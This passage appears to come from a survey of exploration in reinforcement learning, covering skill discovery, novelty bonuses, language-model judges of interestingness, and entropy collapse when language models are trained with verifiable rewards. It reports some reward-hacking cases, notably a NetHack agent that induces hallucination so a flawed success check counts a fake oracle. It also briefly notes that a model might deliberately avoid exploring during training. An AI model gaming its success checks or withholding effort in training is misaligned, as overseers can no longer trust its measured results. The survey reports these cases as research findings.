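Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that skills found by maximising mutual information cannot cover every task. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted, so a policy in a three-state environment might be the point (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The points that policies can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is at a corner.

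The skills are also at corners, so each is optimal for some task. But except in special cases, there are at most as many different skills as states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the agent learns at most ten different skills, while there can be up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more labels only produces duplicate skills. An agent that simply picks its best skill will therefore do worse than it could on many tasks.

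Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more favorable result. If an agent must choose a starting distribution over states before an opponent picks the hardest possible reward, the best choice is the average of the skills' state distributions. However, they assume that the agent can change its distribution directly and exactly, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves from the start. Real agents change their network weights, and have to explore to find out how this affects the states they visit. The theorem is a reason to start learning from the skills, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning in practice.

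### Rewarding distance in time

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, wanted skills that are far apart as well as distinguishable. They measure distance by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and training keeps the outputs for two successive states at most 1 apart. Each skill z is a direction in this space, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is

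(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If z is (1, 0) and a step changes φ by (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.8. The opposite change gives −0.8. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward for an episode is the overall change in φ along z.

If the robot can change the angle of its knee in three steps, the outputs for the two postures can be at most 3 apart, so a skill that only bends the knee can earn at most 3 in total. A skill that takes the robot 200 steps away can earn up to 200. The space has few dimensions, often two or four, so training tends to use them for differences that take many steps to cross. For a walking robot, these are mainly differences in position.

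Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robot tasks. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using only camera images, with coloured floors to show the robots where they were. ICM, RND and similar methods did not fully explore the floor even with a simpler four-legged robot that received its exact joint angles and position. The researchers explain that such a robot can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. The same methods worked reasonably well in a simulated kitchen, where much of the challenge is handling objects.

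Comparing methods by how much of the floor a robot covers favors METRA because of its reward, but METRA also did best or nearly best on most of the tasks the robots learned afterwards. It can reach a goal g without further training by using the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as its skill.

One weakness is that φ measures the same distance in both directions. If a robot can fall off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the outputs for the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart, so climbing back earns almost no reward. The researchers also did not test METRA on Atari games or in environments whose rules change.

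In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2025), Chongyi Zheng and colleagues question the explanation for METRA's success, arguing that mutual information can account for most of its benefits. Their method, contrastive successor features, maximises mutual information and performs about as well as METRA with fewer parts. Like METRA, it compares the features of two successive states, so the disagreement is more about why METRA works than about what the agent should compute.

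### Spreading visits evenly

An agent can also aim to visit all states equally often, without learning separate skills. In 2019, Elad Hazan and colleagues proposed maximising the entropy of the states a policy visits. If an agent divides its time equally among four rooms, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17.

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm gives each state a reward that is larger the less often the agent has visited it, such as −log d, where d is the state's share of visits. A room with a 1% share gets a reward of 4.6, and one with 97% gets 0.03. The algorithm computes a policy for these rewards, adds it to a collection, recalculates the shares for the whole collection, and repeats. A single policy that always heads for the rarest room would soon make that room common and another one rare, so the algorithm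 keeps all the policies and picks one at random for each episode. Hazan and colleagues proved that this is efficient when the agent can list its states.

With images, the agent cannot estimate the share of each state directly. Active Pre-Training (APT), which Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, instead turns observations into features and finds the nearest neighbours of each one in a random sample of past experience. The agent gets more reward when these neighbours are far away. In one version, a neighbour at distance 10 adds log 10, or 2.3, to the reward, and one at distance 0.1 subtracts the same amount. As with pseudo-counts, the features determine which observations count as different, and random pictures on a television may also be far apart.

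*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that even perfect coverage can fail to inform an agent. In an example with three states, every policy that maximises state entropy goes to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. Visits are spread out across many runs, but the agent never learns the unknown fact about its environment in any single run. In a similar example with five states, an agent using the best DIAYN skills makes the informative observation at most half the time.

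### Does pretraining help?

The main practical argument for all these methods is that an agent could explore once without a reward and then learn many tasks quickly. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot and robot arm. Each had four tasks, such as standing, running or reaching for a target.

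The agent trained for up to two million steps on intrinsic reward alone and then for 100,000 steps on the reward for one task. The researchers compared its score with that of an ordinary agent trained on the task for two million steps. They tested eight methods with the same learning algorithm, ran each one ten times, and grouped them into three families.

| Family | Methods | What the agent is rewarded for |
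|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | ICM, RND, ensemble disagreement | Prediction errors or disagreement between models |
| Data-based | APT, ProtoRL | Observations far from earlier ones |
| Competence-based | DIAYN, SMM, APS | States that identify a skill, in some cases combined with variety |

None of the methods solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40% to 70% of the ordinary agent's score. APT and ProtoRL, which compares observations with the centres of clusters, did best when the agent received exact positions and joint angles, while ICM did best with images. The competence-based methods did worse than the other two families overall, and none had the best average on any task.

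When the inputs were exact positions and angles, an agent that started with random weights did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining helped more when the inputs were images, which suggests that much of its benefit came from learning to interpret them. Longer pretraining without a task did not reliably help, and in nine of 18 comparisons performance stayed the same or fell.

The weak results for skills may partly reflect how the agents learned the tasks afterwards. Laskin and colleagues copied the pretrained weights and continued training, and they suggest that methods with separate skills may need a different approach. Their benchmark also predates METRA, so its results for competence-based methods don't cover skills that maximise distance.

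A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores from images with a method that learns a model of the environment during pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark makes this easier because the environment is almost identical in both phases. Pretraining still helped in a second benchmark that changed the robots' appearance and physical conditions, but the researchers warn that using such agents in the real world would require additional precautions.

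## Language models as judges of what is worth exploring

A novelty bonus does not depend on what a new thing is good for, so an agent may receive as much reward for seeing a new arrangement of furniture as for finding a key. People usually know what keys and doors are for before they start playing a video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps them.

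"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" tested people on versions of a platform game similar to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door. Each version had 120 new players, who were not told the goal. Players finished the unaltered version in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of the objects, they took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door, compared with nearly all in the unaltered version. They took 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks hid where the objects were, and 20 minutes when all these visual clues were removed.

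In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions with meaningful pictures and 6,500 without them. An agent with ICM's curiosity bonus needed about 4 million in both cases.

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, so it can supply some of the missing knowledge. But hiding the objects slowed players down more than hiding what the objects meant, and most of the systems below are given the objects as words, so they don't have to identify them.

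### Suggesting goals

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest goals to an agent. Their method, ELLM, repeats four steps:

1. A program describes in words what the agent sees and which kinds of action it can take.
2. The language model suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree that is in view. The program drops any goal the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
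3. The agent acts, and the program describes what it did.
4. Another network measures how similar this description is to each goal. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives it as a reward.

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a similarity of 0.95 would earn 0.95 and a similarity of 0.8 would earn nothing.

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the ELLM agent unlocked about six achievements per episode without any reward from the game, compared with fewer than three for agents with RND or APT. An agent rewarded only for sensible goals from a hand-written list unlocked nine. An agent rewarded for any goal it had not yet achieved in the episode, including nonsense such as drinking a tree, also unlocked fewer than three. This result is the best evidence that ELLM did better because of the language model's choice of goals, and not just because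 the goals were expressed in words.

### Ranking events in NetHack

ELLM queries a language model for new suggestions at every step, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model only before training. It works with the short messages that NetHack displays on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens."

They collected messages from the games of an existing agent and had the model Llama 2 compare them in pairs. A small network then learned a reward r for each message, such that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

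e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If the network gives two messages rewards of 2 and 0, it predicts an 88% chance that Llama 2 will prefer the first. A new agent then trained on these rewards. The program set low rewards to zero and reduced the others each time the same message reappeared in an episode.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. In two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made clear progress, while agents with RND or no bonus never succeeded. A likely reason is that Motif rewards the agent for opening a door, whereas RND gives a bonus only once the agent sees something new behind it.

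The game score still had some influence, because the messages came from agents trained to maximise it. The prompt also mentioned useful aims, such as killing monsters and going deeper. Motif also did well without these hints, though not as well.

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward and the task reward combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never went past the first level. It had learned to make itself hallucinate by killing a yellow mold and eating its corpse. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the oracle.

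The agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", because each reward was harmless by itself. When they reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent went down to look for the real oracle.

*MaestroMotif* (2025), by several of the same researchers, trains a reward of this kind for each of several skills. A language model writes the code that decides when to use each skill.

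### Which tasks are interesting

An agent that chooses its own tasks can use learning progress to avoid those that are too easy or impossible. But it can keep making progress forever on trivial variations, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different ways. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks to be interesting too, by which they roughly mean new and worth learning. They argue that no formula captures this, because an agent that maximises any fixed measure of novelty tends to find trivial ways to raise it. They therefore used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since it has learned from what people write about things they find interesting or boring.

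Their program first gives each task a weight based on the agent's recent progress on it. It then prompts the language model with a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001, so an agent that is progressing equally fast on an interesting task and a boring one will practise the boring one about once for every thousand times it practises the other.

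In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Success rate on interesting tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
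|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 52% | 55 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 78% | 82 |

The researchers decided which tasks were boring, so the second and third columns partly measure whether the model agreed with them. The last column is more convincing because it shows that the agent learned more tasks overall even though it rarely practised the boring ones, presumably because collecting seven pieces of wood takes little extra skill once it can collect one.

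In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 invent the tasks and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model write the code for whole environments. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, and a model then judges whether the new task is different enough to be interesting.

### Choosing where to return and what to try

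The original Go-Explore used a formula to choose archived states and explored from them with random actions. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4 to pick the most promising state in the archive, choose a few actions from there, and decide which new states are worth saving. As in most of the original experiments, the program returns to a state by loading it.

The researchers then replaced GPT-4's decisions one at a time. The table shows success rates on an arithmetic puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, a task in BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions), and a text game about cooking.

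| Version | Make 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of archived state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing actions mattered most in all three, so much of the improvement came from GPT-4 acting sensibly rather than from its judgment of which places were worth exploring. The last row is little evidence about the original method, which was designed for millions of steps, because the BabyAI test allowed only 250.

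The archive helped more in a maze where the agent had to find a coin. Lu and colleagues report that only their method found it. Other agents using GPT-4 without an archive failed every time.

### A curriculum and a library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a Minecraft agent that relies almost entirely on GPT-4 and trains no network. GPT-4 proposes a task based on what the agent carries, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. It then writes a program to carry out the task. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and tries again, up to four times. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has succeeded. If it has, the program goes into a library for later tasks.

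These programs are much like options, except that GPT-4 writes them rather than the agent learning them by trial and error. Within 160 rounds of prompting, the agent found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs. Without the library, it made stone and iron tools in every run but never a diamond tool.

The agent doesn't have to learn to see or move, because it uses ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block. Its results are therefore not comparable with those of agents that play from pixels.

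### Novelty scores from a model

Models have improved a great deal since these systems appeared. In October 2026, Ma, Yang and colleagues tested a newer kind of judge in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* Jev is a commercial model that takes a description and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, without writing any text.

The program prompts Jev to rate how new an action, a transition or a state is, and includes a history with visit counts. The answers range from "zero" to "very high" and have values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while "unknown" counts as 0. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability Jev gives each answer. For example, a 50% probability each for "medium" and "high" gives a score of 0.625. The agent's bonus is this score times a constant, added to the task reward.

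The researchers tested the method on nine MiniGrid tasks and three Atari games, with three runs each. The bonuses helped a DQN agent on some tasks, but no version was best on all of them. Two further experiments suggest that Jev's scores contain more than the visit counts it was given:

- New agents learned better from data collected with the state bonus than from ordinary DQN data in a MiniGrid task with lava, even without the bonus. Both sets of data covered the same amount of the grid on average.
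- On two of three tasks, Jev's own scores worked better than averages of its scores for states with similar visit counts at the same stage of training.

Ma and colleagues do not claim that Jev is better than count-based bonuses in general. Their Atari runs lasted only 50,000 decisions, a thousandth of the usual number.

### What the judge knows and what it misses

A model may already know a game from its training data. People have written a lot about Minecraft and NetHack, so good results there don't show that a model could guide an agent in an unfamiliar environment. Wrong knowledge can also be worse than none. When Dubey and colleagues drew a game's enemies as coins and its ladders as fire, human players took 6.1 minutes to finish the game, longer than when the objects were meaningless blocks.

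A model's suggestions can also be too narrow. In Crafter, ELLM's language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs in order to mine stone. An agent with a count-based bonus would at least get a reward if it made one by accident. Du and colleagues propose adding a bonus such as RND to cover gaps like this.

Finally, an agent trained on a judge's scores will also learn to exploit mistakes in those scores. Nonsensical goals made up 16% of ELLM's suggestions but 32% of the suggestions the agent was rewarded for. The hallucinating agent instead exploited a weakness in the task's own check for success, but it became capable of doing so only with the language model's reward.

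### Can a model explore by itself?

A model that gives good advice about exploration may still explore poorly itself. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models explore in bandit problems. The model repeatedly chose between several buttons, and its only information about them was in its prompt.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly failed to explore well. In many runs, the model stopped trying the best button early and never went back to it, like the agent described earlier that always plays the slot machine with the higher average. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and in only one setup, where it reasoned step by step and received a summary of each button's results instead of the raw history.

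*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that models could learn to classify text from rewards in the prompt. They did badly when the prompt listed every past attempt, and much better when it contained a random selection of successful ones. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models were worse than simple linear regression at picking the best option from past data, but useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions.

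The models in these tests are now old, and bandits are very simple. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the aim is to test whether agents can adapt to new environments as they go. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs, so wasteful exploration lowers it.

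The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the time of release, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the program that connects every company's models to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

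The 2024 results are therefore no longer a good guide to what the best models can do. The difference between the two harnesses suggests that keeping track of past observations still matters a great deal, as it did for GPT-4 with the buttons. The score combines exploration, memory and planning, so it can't show how much each improved.

Some developers have built systems around a language model to organise its exploration. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026 at a cost of $2,986. Developers can study these games in advance, so this score is not comparable with Astra's. Tycho can have a simulator of the game written, test it against what it has seen, and use it to plan. Another system, Retrodict, must check its proposed rules against everything it has recorded before it takes another action.

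## Exploration when language models are trained by reinforcement

Developers also train language models by reinforcement, often on problems whose answers a program can check. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning. The program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the only reward comes after the last token.

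### When every answer is wrong

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

A positive advantage makes the answer likelier, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each group has 16 answers. The chance that a group contains a correct answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. If exactly one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. In the other 98.4% of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On average, it takes about 63 groups to get one with a correct answer. If the model solved the problem one time in ten, 81% of groups would contain a correct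 answer.

This is the same sparse-reward problem as in the combination lock, although a language model's knowledge of human text gives it a much better start than choosing actions at random. What the model learns still depends on what it tries, so a model that can reason about its training could in principle choose not to explore some behaviors. *Exploration Hacking* examines this possibility.

### The fall in entropy

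Researchers usually measure the entropy of a language model's policy at each token and average it over the model's answers. This average tends to fall during RLVR because the model samples its most likely correct solutions most often, training makes them even more likely, and other solutions become rarer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two words, this would be like going from a 95:5 split to 99:1.

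Researchers call a severe fall entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to updates on tokens with positive advantages. Ganqu Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relationship between performance R and entropy H in 2025, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches b − a and cannot rise further. If the formula holds, a model that uses up its entropy early also stops improving early.

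### Counting a problem as solved

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@256 is 23% and pass@1024 is 64%. Researchers average pass@k over many problems. They use pass@1 to measure how reliable a model is, and pass@k with a large k to estimate how many problems it can solve at all.

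Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@64 falls to 50%.

### New solutions or likelier ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

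A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems in one set, at least one answer was validly reasoned. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

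Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that most reinforcement learning runs for language models were too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. A penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, which they replaced periodically so that the model could keep changing. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

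Such failures do not prove that a solution is new, because a model that solves a problem in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model also gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the practical question is whether training finds solutions that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts.

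### The evidence from 2026

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. The model has to shorten a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They first trained a small model from scratch on single replacements. They then used GRPO to train it on whole problems, some of which needed more single replacements than the model had room to write.

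Training taught the model to combine rules it already knew, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These combinations resemble options, since one decision replaces several. At the two hardest levels, the base model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. It also learned to combine steps it already knew.

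A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers, produced faster gains at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

Other results support Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training, however, modestly improved its reasoning.

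The model's earlier training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement mostly raised the probability of solutions it could already produce.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* how a model can gain new solutions while its pass@256 falls. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In their runs, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. Between the 5th and 20th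 pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made the model less likely to repeat the same mistakes. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult test sets.

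*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents that use tools over many steps. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task. In 36 of the 42 cases, the base model gained more from extra attempts by the paper's measure. For one model with 31 billion parameters, the share of online shopping tasks it never solved rose from 12% in the base version to 44% in the post-trained version, while the share it solved every time rose from zero to 26%.

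The developers of these models have not fully disclosed how they trained them, so reinforcement may not have caused the whole effect. The base models also needed a special prompt and more lenient rules for calling tools. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the loss of variety is limited to mathematics and code.

These results suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly raises the probability of solutions the model can already produce, but that it can also combine steps the model can already perform into new solutions. A fall in average pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

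### Keeping entropy up

The simplest remedies act on entropy directly. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO limit how much a token's probability can change in one update, often to about 20%. A probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that too much entropy drowns out what the model could learn from its rewards, and reports that Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes a more selective approach, which orders problems by how much the model's answers differ in meaning, starting with those where they mostly agree, and restricts changes most strongly for the tokens most prone to entropy collapse.

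Oh and colleagues instead adjust the randomness of sampling to each problem, using more for hard problems and less for easy ones. In two agent environments, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks solved over many attempts.

### Bonuses for rare answers

A model can write the same solution in countless ways, so counting exact texts would make almost everything look new. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count only final answers. In their mathematics problems, the base model gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. The bonus for answer a to question x is

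b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N is how often the model has given that answer during training. This is the count bonus from earlier sections, applied to answers instead of game screens.

With this bonus, the model solved more training problems but did not reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it spent too much effort repeating wrong answers. Repeating an action that earned nothing can be useful when rewards are random, as with a slot machine, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time.

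Subtracting a constant from the bonus improved the results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns 0.5 the first time it appears, earns nothing the fourth time, and loses 0.3 the 25th time. Another version penalises repetition only within the current group. If four of eight answers are the same, each of the four loses 3/8. This version kept the model's answers more varied at the end of training. Both versions did better than GRPO on most test measures.

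One can also reward unusual solutions directly. In 2025, Andre He and colleagues proposed giving correct answers a larger reward if the model was unlikely to write them, so that rare solutions do not disappear as common ones become more likely.

### Bonuses from the model's own representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reuse the elliptical bonus from E3B. They average the model's internal activations over all the tokens of an answer to get a feature vector h. The bonus is

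hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all answers in the group

Suppose seven of eight answers have the features (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and λ is 1. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the one with (0, 1) gets 1/2. The program starts over with each group of answers, as E3B does with each episode.

On AIME 2024 competition problems, a model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts as a GRPO model did with 256. It did better than He's method when both had more than 64 attempts, but slightly worse with fewer.

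Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without any training to pick a varied set of answers from a large pool. This usually reduced the number of answers they had to check before finding a correct one, but not when they made the sampling very random. They suspect that incoherent answers looked novel without being correct, which is a form of the noisy-TV problem in which the model itself produces the noise.

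*CDE* measures curiosity by how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. The bonus is the smaller of αB and |r|/κ, where B is this measure, r is the reward, and α and κ are constants. The limit keeps the model from earning more by writing strange text than by solving the problem. Correct answers that had low probability gain the most probability, and wrong answers that had high probability lose the most. Like ICM, CDE rewards surprise, but at the model's own choices rather than the environment's response.

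### Larger models and help from a teacher

It is unclear whether these gains hold for larger models. Song, Tuyls and Chen all trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Two findings are somewhat encouraging. Tuyls and colleagues also tested selecting answers without training, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. Stronger models benefited more, while the weakest sometimes did worse. Oh and colleagues found that larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their finished versions, so larger models may have more variety to preserve.

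No exploration bonus guarantees that a model will ever solve a problem far beyond its reach. In each of three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The method resembles learning Montezuma's Revenge from a demonstration, since the stronger model supplied some solutions that the trained model would otherwise have had to find by exploring.

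### Program code as a measure of novelty

When an agent uses software, newly run code can also signal novelty. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, reward an agent for making a web application run parts of its code for the first time. At each step, a tool counts how many lines, branches, statements and functions have run at least once. The reward is 1 if the total has risen and 0 otherwise.

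The count does not reset when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent cannot earn the same reward twice. A picture that changes at random would also earn nothing if the same code displays it. As the agent uses up the easy discoveries, it needs longer sequences of actions to find new code.

The agent must remember what it has already tried, but nobody can say in advance what its memory should contain. Tian and colleagues therefore trained the memory and the policy together. A fixed 2-billion-parameter model compresses each past step into one vector. A trainable layer converts these vectors into input for a second model, with 7 billion parameters, which chooses the next action.

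Tian and colleagues trained their agent to imitate a general-purpose language model exploring 86 applications, keeping each episode only up to its last discovery. The agent did not learn by trial and error, so the experiment tests code coverage more as a way to select training data than as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Each agent then had 50 steps in each of ten unfamiliar applications. The table shows the average number of steps that ran new code.

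| Agent | Steps with new code | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' agent | 20.7 | 2,122 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text and screenshots | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 8.4 | 5,960 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5, 8B version | 5.9 | 5,864 |

The new agent explored about as well as Gemini, which received its full history as text, and the new agent used far fewer tokens. Its lead over the last two agents is harder to interpret because they differ from it in both memory and purpose. Their developers designed them to complete tasks, not to run as much code as possible.

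The agent still got stuck in one shopping application, where it kept clicking on items behind a pop-up window. Running new code is only a rough sign of progress, since triggering an error message can earn the agent the same reward as completing a purchase.

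## Whether a drive for novelty matters for future agents

An agent can develop a tendency to explore without an exploration bonus. Tian and colleagues' web agent, for example, learned to explore by imitation. But an agent trained with a bonus may stop exploring once the bonus is removed.

### A bonus, a disposition or a means to an end

At least three things can make an agent look curious. A training bonus is a reward for novelty that developers compute during training and then switch off. A lasting disposition is the trained agent's tendency to seek novelty even when this has drawbacks and serves none of its other goals. Instrumental information-seeking means finding things out because the answers help with another goal, as when a doctor orders a blood test before choosing a treatment.

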